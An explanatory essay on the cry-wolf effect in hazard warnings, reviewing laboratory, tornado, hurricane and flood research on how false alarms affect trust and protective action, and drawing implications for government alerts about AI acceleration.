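# The Cry-Wolf Effect in Hazard Warnings and What It Implies for AI Alerts

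## What is the cry-wolf effect, and what counts as a false alarm?

The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people less likely to believe warnings or respond to them. The name comes from the fable, usually credited to Aesop, of a shepherd boy who falsely shouts "wolf" so often that the villagers ignore him when a wolf attacks the sheep. Forecasters and civil-defence officials worry about the effect, and the worry alone can change what they do. According to Savage, Baker and colleagues (1984), as Hurricane Alicia approached the Texas coast in 1983, officials who had earlier ordered an evacuation that proved unnecessary decided against recommending another because they feared they would be accused of being wrong again.

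The same problem arises for governments that watch for AI acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If a government acts early on signs of acceleration and the danger does not appear, people may not believe its next warning. An escalation ladder is a series of government responses, called rungs, each of which requires stronger evidence than the last. A low rung might be a requirement that developers report certain measurements, and a high rung might be an order to stop a training run.

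Most false alarms will come from the lower levels of response, because governments take those steps on weak evidence. Some of these steps will be precautionary triggers, which are safeguards that people switch on because they cannot rule out a danger, before anyone has shown that it exists. The credibility loss from such a step is the drop in response to later warnings because people judged the step unnecessary. There have been too few AI alerts to establish a track record, so nearly everything known about this loss comes from tornado and storm warnings, hospital alarms and laboratory experiments.

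### The fable as a hypothesis

The cry-wolf hypothesis is that people who have experienced false alarms will believe a warning less, or do less about it, than people who face the same hazard and receive the same warning but have not experienced false alarms. It also holds that this gap will widen as false alarms accumulate. If both groups respond alike, or the experienced group responds more, the hypothesis fails for that hazard. In practice, it is hard to find groups that differ only in their experience of false alarms. People who have heard many tornado sirens usually live where tornadoes are common, and they may know more about storms and have better shelters than people who have heard few.

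Two literatures use different names for the idea. Major and Atwood, in *Understanding the Influence of the "Cry Wolf Hypothesis" and "False Alarm Effect"*, note that writers often use the terms interchangeably, and they use "false alarm effect" for both. The difference between one false alarm and many is more important. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from the Warning Research Centre at University College London, treats these as different cases and holds that later response usually does not drop if the public understands why a false alarm happened. A government near the bottom of an AI ladder would have had one or two false alarms, so the evidence on single false alarms is more relevant to it than the evidence on sirens that sound every spring.

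### Breznitz's cancelled shocks

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the first long series of experiments on the hypothesis, which he reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive a strong electric shock at a stated time. They had not felt the shock beforehand, and they could follow its approach on a clock. Breznitz measured their fear by recording their heart rate and skin conductance. He then cancelled the shock and later announced a new one. He called the drop in fear from the first warning to the second the false alarm effect.

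Fear rose with the threat and fell with the cancellation, and a cancelled threat weakened the reaction to the next one. This weakening was greater when the cancelled threat had been highly probable, and it increased with the similarity between the old threat and the new one. Breznitz also tried explaining that he had cancelled the shock because of information he had not had when he first announced it, but the explanation did not restore credibility. That result is hard to reconcile with Mackie's advice to explain false alarms to the public, because officials who have to account for an unnecessary precaution will nearly always give the same explanation, that new information has come in since.

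If the other two results carried over to government warnings, a hedged warning that failed would do less harm than a confident one, and a false alarm about one kind of AI danger would do most harm to the next warning of the same kind. It is far from certain that they would carry over. Breznitz chose the laboratory because he thought the phenomenon too complicated to study in its natural setting, but that setting is the one that matters to people who issue warnings. Outside the laboratory, warnings come months or years apart, and people also judge the danger by looking at the sky and asking their neighbours.

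Heart rate is also an imperfect measure of credibility. In a 1971 experiment, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for an unavoidable shock and gave half of them a second stressful task, which ended thirty seconds before the shock was due. Judging by heart rate, that half feared the shock less than the people who simply waited, although both groups expected the same shock. Measured fear can therefore fall while belief in the danger stays the same, and some of the drop after a cancelled threat could have a similar cause.

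Breznitz knew that fear and self-protection might not go together, and he tried to separate them. In the later experiments, participants could protect themselves at any moment before the shock and had three minutes to decide. The warning came in three stages, A, B and C. Breznitz reports that most of those who protected themselves did so immediately after Warning A, so in the next experiment he used the instructions to control how long people had to decide. This early timing matters for any graded system of alerts, because if people decide at the first message, a more strongly worded second message may come too late to change their minds.

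### Counting hits and false alarms

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event it warned of. To count false alarms, an agency needs to say what the event is, where it has to happen and by when. The United States National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no funnel touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in force. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, set out the four possible results.

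| | The event happens | No event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning | Missed event | All clear |

Three measures of a warning system come out of these four cells.

- False alarm ratio (FAR) = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms). This is the share of warnings that turned out false.
- False positive rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + all clears). This is the share of event-free periods in which a warning went out anyway.
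- Detection probability = hits ÷ (hits + missed events). This is the share of real events that had a warning before them.

People often confuse the FAR with the false positive rate, but the two can differ widely. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 weeks, and a hazard strikes in 20 of them. The system detects 90% of hazards and has a false positive rate of 5%. It then has 18 hits and 2 missed events, and it gives false alarms in 49 of the 980 quiet weeks. Of its 67 warnings, 49 are false, so the FAR is 73%, although the false positive rate is only 5%.

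The FAR is this high because the hazard is rare. If *p* is the share of periods with a hazard, *d* the detection probability and *f* the false positive rate, then FAR = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. With the same detector, the FAR would drop to 18% if hazards struck in 200 of the 1,000 weeks and rise to about 97% if they struck in only 2. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that even a very sensitive automated detector with a very strict threshold gives mostly false warnings, because the dangerous condition it detects is usually so rare. They add that operators then often respond slowly or not at all. Where staff have to work among very many alarms, this is called alarm fatigue.

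Trainor and colleagues put the FAR for tornado warnings at 74% over the five years before they wrote, about the same as in the example. The false positive rate also depends on the number of quiet periods, which can't be counted without first deciding how long a period is. Counting the example in days instead of weeks puts the same 49 false alarms among 6,980 quiet days, which gives a false positive rate of 0.7%, but the FAR is still 73%. An agency that wants to look good can therefore accurately quote a tiny false positive rate for a system whose warnings are wrong about three times in four.

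The example also shows that the cry-wolf effect can occur without anyone making a mistake. False alarms have lowered the belief of a resident who has heard all 67 warnings and puts the chance that the next one is real at 27%, but he has read the record accurately. Whether he should still take shelter depends on how the burden of sheltering compares with the loss it would prevent, which is the reasoning behind the cost-loss model. The effect is dangerous when people stop protecting themselves even though protection is still worth the trouble.

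A warner can always cut false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but will then miss more events. Frequent false alarms give people a reason to comply less, where compliance means taking the recommended action when a warning comes. Missed events may instead damage reliance, which means taking no precautions while the system is silent. If a siren fails to sound before a disaster, people have a reason to stop relying on its silence.

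### Near misses

The four cells do not record how close a warning came to being right. A tornado warning counts as a false alarm whether the tornado touched down a mile outside the warned area or never formed. In *False Alarms and Close Calls*, Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) objected to this yes-or-no scoring and proposed a spectrum instead. It runs from an event with no warning, through events that were worse than the warning, as forecast, or weaker than the warning, to a warning with no event.

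A near miss is an event that occurred close by, or in weaker form, and spared the people warned. Separating near misses from plain false alarms matters because a near miss could either raise or lower people's trust in warnings. Someone who drives past flattened houses in the next town may conclude that the forecasters are competent, or that tornadoes always miss. A study that groups near misses with completely empty warnings might find no average effect when there were two opposite ones. Placing an event on the spectrum between the two does not predict which reaction will be more common.

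Even specialists do not agree on the vocabulary. Mackie's briefing note defines a near miss as an event without a warning that could have caused harm and did not, which would exclude the tornado in the next town if a warning had gone out for it. Trainor and colleagues found that the public varies even more in what it calls a false alarm. Some cases do not fit any scheme well. On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system registered a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted over a million people. *Monitoring Public Reaction to an Unnecessary Earthquake Early Warning Alert*, by Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, describes this as the country's first public alert of this kind. The explosion was real even though there was no earthquake, and the paper calls the alert "unnecessary" in preference to other terms.

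The definitions are harder to apply to warnings about AI acceleration, for two reasons. First, a tornado warning expires within the day, but a warning that AI research may soon outrun human oversight has no expiry date unless its issuer sets one. Without a date, a critic can call the warning false after six months while a supporter calls it pending after ten years. Second, the public cannot check the calibration of a government that has issued only one warning. Mackie's note compares a well-made warning to fire insurance, which a householder does not regret buying just because the house didn't burn. That is right about any single warning stated as a probability, but a series of such warnings can still be badly calibrated.

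The other difficulty is that responding to a warning may prevent the event. Sheltering doesn't change a tornado's path, so forecasters can check the warning against what happened. In one version of the fable, however, the boy really does see a wolf, the villagers' noise scares it off before they arrive, and they go home convinced that he lied. If a safeguard slowed a dangerous development, the government that had warned of it would likewise seem to have raised a false alarm.

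### Five outcomes that studies measure

Researchers studying the cry-wolf effect in the field have measured at least five different things: how accurate people think the warnings are, how much they trust the issuer, what they say they would do next time, what they report having done, and how many people were killed or hurt. A result for one of these measures may not hold for the others, and much of the apparent contradiction in this literature comes from treating them as the same.

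Perceived accuracy can differ from the actual record. The National Weather Service has no routine way of telling the public that a warning was false and does not actively publicise its yearly FAR, so people form their own impressions. Trainor and colleagues found that a county's actual FAR did not predict how often its residents thought warnings were false, but it did predict whether they took protective action. A survey that measured only perceptions would have missed this link between false alarms and behaviour.

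People may trust an agency less and still go down to the basement when it issues a warning, because doing so takes little effort. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) linked false alarms and missed events to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker response, but the response was to a hypothetical tornado. Stated intentions are easy to collect, and people can state them without having to act on them. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State whose siren has sounded falsely many times, a resident told the magazine Nautilus that she no longer trusts it and would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. She may well wait, but she has also said that she would probably feel a rush of panic, and nobody knows which reaction would decide what she did.

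Reported action is closer to what warners care about. Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done about a specific recent warning, and finished collecting answers within a month of each event to limit memory errors. The answers are still self-reported.

Simmons and Sutter's finding that tornadoes cause more casualties where the FAR is higher has carried such weight because casualty counts do not depend on anyone's memory or candour. But casualties are only indirect evidence of how people behaved, as the two economists acknowledge. Casualties also depend on the tornado's strength, the time it struck and whether people had solid shelter. A family can die in a mobile home after obeying a siren at once, and many people can ignore one unharmed if the tornado crosses only empty fields.

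## Do more false tornado warnings make people shelter less?

The evidence conflicts. Tornadoes in the United States kill more people in areas where a larger share of the warnings prove false. In a telephone survey, residents of such areas were also less likely to say they had acted on a warning. But in an online survey with five times as many respondents, the local share of false warnings made no difference.

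Tornado warnings are useful for studying this question because the National Weather Service issues many of them and records whether a tornado followed. The share of false warnings also varies by area, so researchers can compare areas, although these differ in many other ways.

Most of the argument rests on four studies. Three have already come up: Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the telephone survey by Trainor and colleagues, and *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues. The fourth is Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which surveyed people in the Southeast about how they had responded to past warnings.

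| Study | Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | Deaths and injuries | Higher local FAR, more casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 telephone interviews after 17 events, 2008–2010 | Reported action in a recent event | Higher county FAR, less action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Large regional survey | Trust and intended response | Lower perceived accuracy, less trust, weaker intended response |
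| Lim and colleagues | 4,162 people in four online surveys, 2016 | Reported action after a past warning | No link with county FAR |

### Deaths in areas with many false alarms

Simmons and Sutter used a regression to estimate how tornado deaths and injuries changed with the local FAR while other measured factors stayed the same. According to Lim and colleagues, those factors included the tornado's strength, how often tornadoes struck the area and how much advance warning people had. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher where the local FAR was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance between an area's FAR and the average). At those rates, a tornado that would kill ten people in an area with an average FAR would kill about 11 to 13 in an area one standard deviation above average.

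Simmons and Sutter measured the FAR over areas of different sizes and periods of different lengths, and found the effect each time. They estimated that the fall in the national FAR over the period had cut deaths by 4% to 11%.

An area with a high FAR may be deadlier for reasons unrelated to whether people believe warnings. The Southeast has many brief, weak tornadoes, which have made scientists worry about too many false alarms there. It also has many mobile homes, which give little protection. If a regression uses poor housing data, it will attribute some of the deaths caused by flimsy homes to false alarms. Changing the area or period over which the FAR is measured doesn't remove that problem.

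### What people say they did

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in counties where forecasters had just issued a tornado warning or a tornado had just struck. They compared what people said they had done with their county's average false alarm ratio (FAR) over three years.

The odds that a person had acted (the probability of acting divided by the probability of not acting) were about 2% lower for each extra percentage point of FAR, and 18% lower for ten extra points. If 60% of people acted in a county with a FAR of 65%, about 55% would act in a county with a FAR of 75%. The effect on sheltering was larger: ten more points of FAR went with 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Other things mattered more than false alarms. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting by about as much as a FAR 38 points higher.

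Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the FAR and protective behaviour, and they urged significant caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried gave an interview, partly because the researchers called each landline at most four times so they could finish while memories were fresh. Of the respondents, 31% were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' residents. This unrepresentative sample would bias the comparison between counties if the sort of person who answered differed between counties with high and low FARs, which is possible, since response rates ranged from 4% to 18%.

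The small number of counties is a more serious weakness. Everyone in a county has the same FAR, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different FARs. A standard regression treats the interviews as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A few counties with unusual storms could have produced the result.

The storms may also have affected both the FAR and whether people sheltered. The regression did not include the strength of the tornado, although the events ranged from false alarms to tornadoes near the top of the damage scale. The three-year FAR also included the year of the event. In a county with few warnings, a real tornado lowers the FAR and gives people a visible reason to shelter. A false alarm raises the FAR without giving them that reason, so some link between a high FAR and not sheltering would appear even if nobody remembered any earlier warning.

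The surveys by Lim and colleagues avoided some of these problems but had others. A survey company recruited adults in twelve southeastern states in July and August 2016. The researchers removed unusually fast and slow responses, which left 4,049, including 995 from people who lived in mobile homes. They used postal codes to match each person to their county's FAR over the previous five years. Neither the FAR nor the number of warnings in the county predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning.

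People who believed the FAR was higher were more likely to have acted, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Each extra point of perceived FAR raised the odds of having acted by 0.8%. The odds also rose by 1.4% to 1.7% for each extra point in how accurate people thought tornado alerts were. The two ratings were almost unrelated, although a person who thinks that most warnings are false should also think that they are inaccurate.

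This could happen if sheltering affects how many false alarms people remember. People who shelter at every warning have good reason to remember the times when no tornado came, while people who don't shelter may hardly notice them. Some respondents may also give high numbers on any scale from 0 to 100. Either explanation would produce the result even if false alarms made no one more careful, so the result is poor evidence that they do.

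### Why the surveys disagree

One possible reason is that the false alarm ratio (FAR) varied too little in the Southeast for an effect to show. The average in Lim's sample was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over the five years had been false. The FAR also ignores the number of warnings. If no tornado came, a county with two warnings and a county with twenty would both have a FAR of 100%, though residents of the second would have received ten times as many false warnings.

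The narrow range cannot be the whole explanation, because the samples were large enough to detect an effect of the size that Trainor and colleagues found. The published coefficients and standard errors give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably consistent with the data. For a FAR ten points higher, Trainor's interval runs from 6% to 29% lower odds of acting. The largest reduction within Lim's intervals is about 3% for one pair of surveys and 6% for the other, so they barely overlap with Trainor's. However, Trainor's interval is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for the small number of counties.

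Trainor's respondents described an event less than a month old, whereas Lim's described a past warning that could have been much older. People recalling an old warning may report what they think they usually do, a weakness Lim and colleagues acknowledge. If this made the answers less accurate, it would hide a real effect. The two surveys also defined action differently. Trainor and colleagues counted looking for more information as protective action, while Lim and colleagues asked about a physical response such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies.

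None of these studies compares people who have heard false alarms with people who have heard none. Only about 1% of Lim's respondents lived in a county with a FAR of zero. Both surveys mostly compare people used to many false alarms with people used to more, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the first one or two false alarms, which matter most for AI alerts.

### How can people react to a rate they do not notice?

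People in these surveys greatly underestimated how often tornado warnings are false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how often this happens from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 64.8% chose 1 or 2, although more than half the warnings were false in most of the areas. Lim and colleagues found that people estimated 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and that their estimates were almost uncorrelated with their county's record (about 0.01). A Japanese survey about floods also found that actual and perceived FARs were unrelated. If residents do not know the FAR, it is unclear how it could have changed what Trainor's respondents did.

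Part of the answer may be what people mean by a false alarm. Trainor's team asked people to describe one in their own words. The largest group, 41.1%, described a warning that forecasters had good reason to issue but that did not come true. Another 35.2% described a warning issued without good reason, such as one based on a mistaken sighting or a lie. Another 6.8% described a malfunction or a siren test, 6.1% said only that nothing had happened, 8.5% could not say, and 2.3% said false alarms don't exist.

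Someone who counts only blunders and lies as false alarms can go through ten warnings without a tornado and truthfully report that false alarms are rare, yet still learn to expect that nothing will happen. The reasons Lim's respondents gave for not acting fit this account. Nearly twice as many cited previous experience that they were not in danger (868 people) as said they did not believe the alert was accurate (459). People can discount a warning because earlier storms missed them and still think well of the forecasters.

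Most of Trainor's respondents had just had a real tornado in their county, and the researchers note that this may also have affected the ratings. A tornado that follows a warning could restore trust in the system within days, in which case ratings given after the storm would be poor evidence of what people thought when the siren sounded.

False alarms could also affect whether people shelter by changing how others react. Households take cues from neighbours, employers and local television, and 443 of Lim's respondents said they had not acted because no one else was acting. If a long run of false alarms makes a few influential people slower to react, others could follow their example without having an opinion of the FAR. This is plausible, but none of the four studies tests it.

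It is also possible that the FAR had no influence, and that counties with high FARs simply have storms that look less threatening. Cutting false alarms would make people respond more if they learn from uneventful warnings, but it would change nothing if the FAR only reflects how threatening the storms look.

### Trust and intentions

The link that Ripberger and colleagues found from errors to trust to intended response does depend on what people perceive. The team matched survey answers to archives of warnings and tornadoes, and found that perceptions of accuracy partly reflected the errors people had been exposed to. Knowledge and demographic characteristics explained some of the remaining variation in those perceptions.

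Ripberger and colleagues found that perceptions track the record, whereas Lim and colleagues report a near-zero correlation. But the measures differ, because Ripberger and colleagues asked about accuracy in general and counted missed events as well as false alarms. People may notice missed events even if they do not notice the FAR, since a tornado without a siren is more memorable than a false alarm.

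The relationship also weakens with each link in a chain like this. Suppose, for illustration, that errors correlate with perceived accuracy, perceived accuracy with trust, and trust with intended response, each at 0.3. If there is no other route between errors and intended response, they correlate at less than 0.03. Each link can be real and statistically clear in a large survey even though errors and intended response are almost unrelated. The link between trust and response is also uncertain outside hypothetical cases. In Trainor's data, people who trusted their local weather providers were somewhat more likely to have acted, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

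When Lim's team asked people directly what they would do after a false alarm, 55% said they would be more likely to look for further information before deciding whether to act, and 38.3% said they would be more likely to second-guess the next warning. But 57.9% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. Asked how they felt when a warning proved false, people reported mostly relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself. People may have given the answers they thought a responsible person should give, but the answers suggest that a false tornado alarm, which usually means a few minutes in a safe room, doesn't cause much resentment. A false alarm that made people lose money or work might cause more.

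### Joplin

The tornado that struck Joplin, Missouri, a city of about 50,000 people, on 22 May 2011 gave forecasters a more vivid reason to worry about false alarms than any statistical study did. It had winds above 200 miles per hour, directly killed 158 people and injured more than 1,000, according to the National Weather Service's *NWS Central Region service assessment* (2011). The first warning that included the city went out at 5:17 p.m., about 24 minutes before the tornado arrived, according to Live Science. That should have been enough time for people in its path to reach shelter.

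A Weather Service team then interviewed about 100 people, including residents, emergency responders and city officials, according to Claims Journal's *Many in Joplin, Missouri Ignored Initial Tornado Warnings* (2011). The team's assessment, quoted in MPR News' *Joplin tornado report; Did "optimisim bias" kill?* (2011), found that most of those surveyed had become "desensitized or complacent" about sirens because they thought the sirens sounded often. Most residents did not protect themselves until they had a further sign of danger, such as seeing the tornado, hearing urgency in a broadcast or hearing a siren for the second time.

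This is weak evidence for the cry-wolf effect, though it is consistent with it. The team interviewed survivors in one city after the tornado and had no similar city where sirens sounded less often for comparison. Residents complained about how often sirens sounded, which is not the same as the share of warnings that were false. The Weather Service does not run the sirens, so a city may sound them more often than forecasters issue warnings. People also commonly look for confirmation of a danger whether or not they have heard false alarms. Fox News reported that the assessment called the relationships between false alarms, complacency and credibility "highly complex".

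The response in Joplin also differed from that in Breznitz's laboratory, where most of the volunteers who protected themselves did so at the first of three warnings. The volunteers had only the experimenter's word, whereas people in Joplin could look out of the window or turn on the television. When people can check a danger for themselves, a first alert may mostly prompt them to do so. The time between the first alert and the danger would then be more valuable, because people would spend part of it looking for proof.

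### Fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes

Harold Brooks of the National Severe Storms Laboratory named the Joplin findings as a key reason for forecasters' new focus on false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. James Spann, a television meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false, told the newspaper he had "no doubt" that the high FAR had killed people in 2011.

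From 2011 to 2015, the national FAR fell from 73% to 70%. Over the same years, the detection probability fell from 75% to 58%, and the average lead time, the notice people have before a tornado touches down, fell from 15 minutes to 8.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined 31 years of records. The share of tornadoes that had a warning before they touched down rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011, then fell to 63% in 2012 and 47% in 2014, the lowest since 1994. Warnings also became shorter, with many now lasting 30 minutes instead of 45, which makes them more likely to expire before the tornado forms.

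Brooks and Correia ruled out some other causes. Tornadoes were about as strong and lasted about as long as before, and forecasters were no worse at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. Forecasters seemed to be waiting for more evidence before issuing a warning. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where nobody was pressing forecasters to cut false alarms, showed little or no change in 2012. That comparison makes it likely that pressure to cut false alarms caused the change in tornado warnings, although Brooks and Correia inferred this from the records and did not interview forecasters.

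Brooks and Correia calculated that, at the FAR and level of skill of the time, each one-point cut in the FAR should lower the detection rate by about two points. The actual drop between 2011 and 2015 was larger, partly because of the shorter warnings.

The number of false alarms fell by much more than the FAR did. Suppose 1,000 tornadoes occur and each one that forecasters detect has its own warning. With the 2011 figures, 750 tornadoes have warnings and there are about 2,030 false alarms. With the 2015 figures, 580 have warnings and there are about 1,350 false alarms. That is about a third fewer false alarms but 170 more missed tornadoes, or one for every four false alarms avoided. About 80% of the warnings that forecasters stopped issuing would have been false, only slightly more than the share among all warnings before, so the FAR hardly changed.

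Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends partly on how strongly people respond to the FAR. If Trainor's estimate is right, and if 60% of people act on a warning when the FAR is 73%, cutting the FAR to 70% would raise that share to a little over 61%. But fewer people would have a warning to act on, so the share of people in a tornado's path who had a warning and acted on it would drop from 45% to about 36%. To keep it at 45%, about 78% of people would have to act on a warning, a far bigger rise than any of the surveys would suggest.

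The calculation is too harsh in treating all tornadoes alike. Most of the extra missed tornadoes were weak, and weak tornadoes kill few people. An emergency manager in Minnesota told the Monitor that in most of his state, weak ones hit cornfields and forests. The number of false alarms people hear may also matter, and it fell by more than the FAR did. However, Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and lead time affect casualties about equally, and concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

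Researchers still disagree about whether a high FAR makes people shelter less, but forecasters who feared the cry-wolf effect tried to lower it, and this left many more tornadoes without a warning. Officials made a similar choice when they held back from a second evacuation before Hurricane Alicia, though that was a single decision, while forecasters tried to lower the FAR across the country for years.

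The way the Weather Service measures success may have made the choice easier. According to *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* (Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway, 2024), the agency still judges its tornado warnings against fixed targets for detection probability, FAR and lead time, whatever the tornado's strength. Missing a tornado in an empty field counts the same towards the detection target as missing one that flattens a town. None of the targets measures whether anyone took shelter.

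## Do people stop evacuating after hurricanes, floods and tsunamis that did not come?

Most people who leave for a hurricane that misses them seem to leave again for the next one. The evidence on floods and tsunamis is more mixed. In one Japanese study, a single false tsunami warning made people much less likely to evacuate.

False alarms should frustrate people more after an evacuation than after sheltering from a tornado. A family that evacuates may lose days of work, pay for a hotel and sit in traffic for hours, only to come home to an undamaged house. These burdens also give people a reason to stay home even if they fully believe the warning, so a drop in evacuations does not always mean that people believe warnings less.

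### Two evacuations in one summer

In the summer of 1996, forecasts showed Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran heading for South Carolina. Each time the governor ordered almost the same evacuation of the whole coast, and each time the storm came ashore in North Carolina, leaving South Carolina with mostly wind damage. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether the first order had weakened the response to the second. In *Crying Wolf*, a talk about the results, Dow (1998) described interviews with 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach, both on the coast. Interviewers stopped residents at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores less than two weeks after Fran, and about three-quarters of those approached agreed to answer.

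In all, 42% evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm, and 76% made the same choice both times. If the three figures describe the same people, about 39% left both times, 37% stayed both times, 21% left only for Fran and 3% left only for Bertha.

| | Left for Fran | Stayed for Fran |
|---|---|---|
| Left for Bertha | 39% | 3% |
| Stayed for Bertha | 21% | 37% |

Only about 3% left for Hurricane Bertha and then stayed for Hurricane Fran, the change in behaviour that the cry-wolf hypothesis predicts. More than nine in ten of the people who left for Bertha left again for Fran about eight weeks later.

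This doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. More people would probably have left for the stronger storm anyway, and perhaps even more would have left if Bertha had never threatened them. Dow did not compare her respondents with people who had faced only the second order. A few respondents may also have been away for one of the storms, because the interviewers accepted anyone who had been in the area for either.

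Dow's team also asked what people would do if another hurricane approached. Nearly half (48%) said it would depend, 21% said they would stay, and the rest said they would leave. Of those who planned to stay, 81% had stayed for both storms. Their most common reason was that they thought their home was at least as safe as anywhere else, while others had to work. Only a few mentioned the storms that had missed, although one complained that government leaders had cried wolf too often. Dow concluded that false alarms had played only a minor role. She was more worried about residents who would not leave under any circumstances. She put them at almost a third, well above the 21% who had said they would stay.

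In the interviews, 6% to 8% of people named the governor's office as their most reliable source of information, while 15% to 18% named the Weather Channel. Of those who said their next decision would depend on something, fewer than 2% named an official order. Dow took these answers as a sign that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. But she had no ratings from before Bertha, and South Carolinians may never have thought of their governor as a good source on hurricanes. Evacuees also named the governor's order and media reports almost equally often as the main thing that had convinced them to leave.

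Still, people may have trusted officials less and left anyway because they could see the storm's track on television. If so, the number of evacuees would not show that loss of trust, which would appear only in hazards that the public could not follow for itself.

A much larger body of hurricane research addresses the question only indirectly. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of responses to real hurricane warnings with 11 studies of hypothetical hurricanes. The consistently important factors were official warnings, living in a mobile home, living in a risk area, seeing storm conditions, seeing what other people did, and expecting severe harm to oneself. Having evacuated unnecessarily before was not among them.

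A factor can be missing from such a list because it has no effect, because its effects vary, or because few researchers measured it, and the last may be true of false alarms. Hurricane researchers have usually controlled for past experience rather than studied it closely, and a simple question about experience can put a family that evacuated for nothing in the same group as one that lost its roof. The importance of official warnings is better evidence that false alarms have not destroyed trust in officials. People on hurricane coasts hear many warnings about storms that go elsewhere, and if these had destroyed that trust, an official warning would be unlikely to remain one of the most consistent reasons for leaving.

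### Lucky escapes

Bertha and Fran were near misses for South Carolina, and a near miss can make people less careful even if their trust in forecasters does not change. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. They argue that knowing about earlier near misses lowers people's sense of the risk, and that people who think a risk is low do little to protect themselves. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, they found this pattern among both professional risk experts and the general public, for floods as well as hurricanes.

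The cost-loss model shows how this can happen. Suppose a family thinks that leaving would cost $1,000 and that being at home in a flood would be as bad as losing $20,000. Leaving is worthwhile if they think the chance of a flood is above 5%. They think the hurricane has a 40% chance of striking their town and, if it does, a 25% chance of flooding their house. Multiplying the two gives a 10% chance of a flood, so they leave.

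Now suppose a hurricane strikes the town and the house stays dry. The family still trusts the forecasters and would put the chance of a strike at 40% after the next warning, but they now think their house would flood in only 10% of strikes. That makes their estimated chance of flooding 4%, so they stay. A neighbour who had stopped trusting the forecasters might cut his estimate of the chance of a strike from 40% to 15% without changing his estimate of how often a strike would flood his house. He would also arrive at about 4% and stay. The two households would behave the same way, but a better forecasting record would persuade only the neighbour to evacuate again.

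It is reasonable to learn something from a lucky escape. Suppose that half the houses in the street flood in 40% of strikes and the other half in 10%, and that no one knows which houses are which. If the family's house stays dry in one strike, they should lower their estimate of its chance of flooding in the next strike from 25% to 22%. After three strikes without flooding, they should lower it to about 17%. Dropping to 10% after one storm is an overreaction. A storm that turned away, as Bertha did, should not change this estimate at all, because it did not test any house against a direct hit.

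Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, extended this work to decisions about a household and a Caribbean cruise under threat. They found that people underestimated later dangers and took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who issue warnings could try to prevent this by stressing how close the disaster came, which gives the public less reason to think they were safe all along. But these were not real evacuations, and the participants did not have to face the consequences of their decisions.

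The near-miss account fits the South Carolina residents who planned to stay next time. Most had stayed through both storms without disaster, and they talked far more about the safety of their homes than about bad forecasts. But they may have been right that their homes were safe. Dow said the residents' judgments of their own houses concerned her, but she did not inspect the houses.

### Flood warnings in Japan and France

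In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, a region of southern Japan with heavy rain and frequent flood warnings, and calculated each municipality's FAR. As with tornadoes, the actual FAR did not predict the FAR that residents perceived. But people who perceived a higher FAR were less likely to evacuate, whereas Lim and colleagues had found that people who perceived a higher FAR for tornado warnings were more likely to take shelter.

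People may misjudge the warning record because the Japan Meteorological Agency warns a whole municipality, while residents judge by the river near their own home. Residents also have their own idea of what counts as a correct warning. Most of the Kyushu respondents counted a warning as a hit if the river reached a dangerous level or burst its banks, even if their own house stayed dry. This generous definition should have made them less inclined to see false alarms. However respondents defined a hit, there was still no link between actual and perceived FAR.

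If perceived FAR does not come from the record, what it measures is unclear. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that people who distrust the authorities may perceive more false alarms. Distrust could then explain both the perception and the reluctance to leave. People who stayed at home may also justify this afterwards by remembering the warnings as usually wrong. In either case, an agency could cut its FAR substantially without persuading more people to evacuate.

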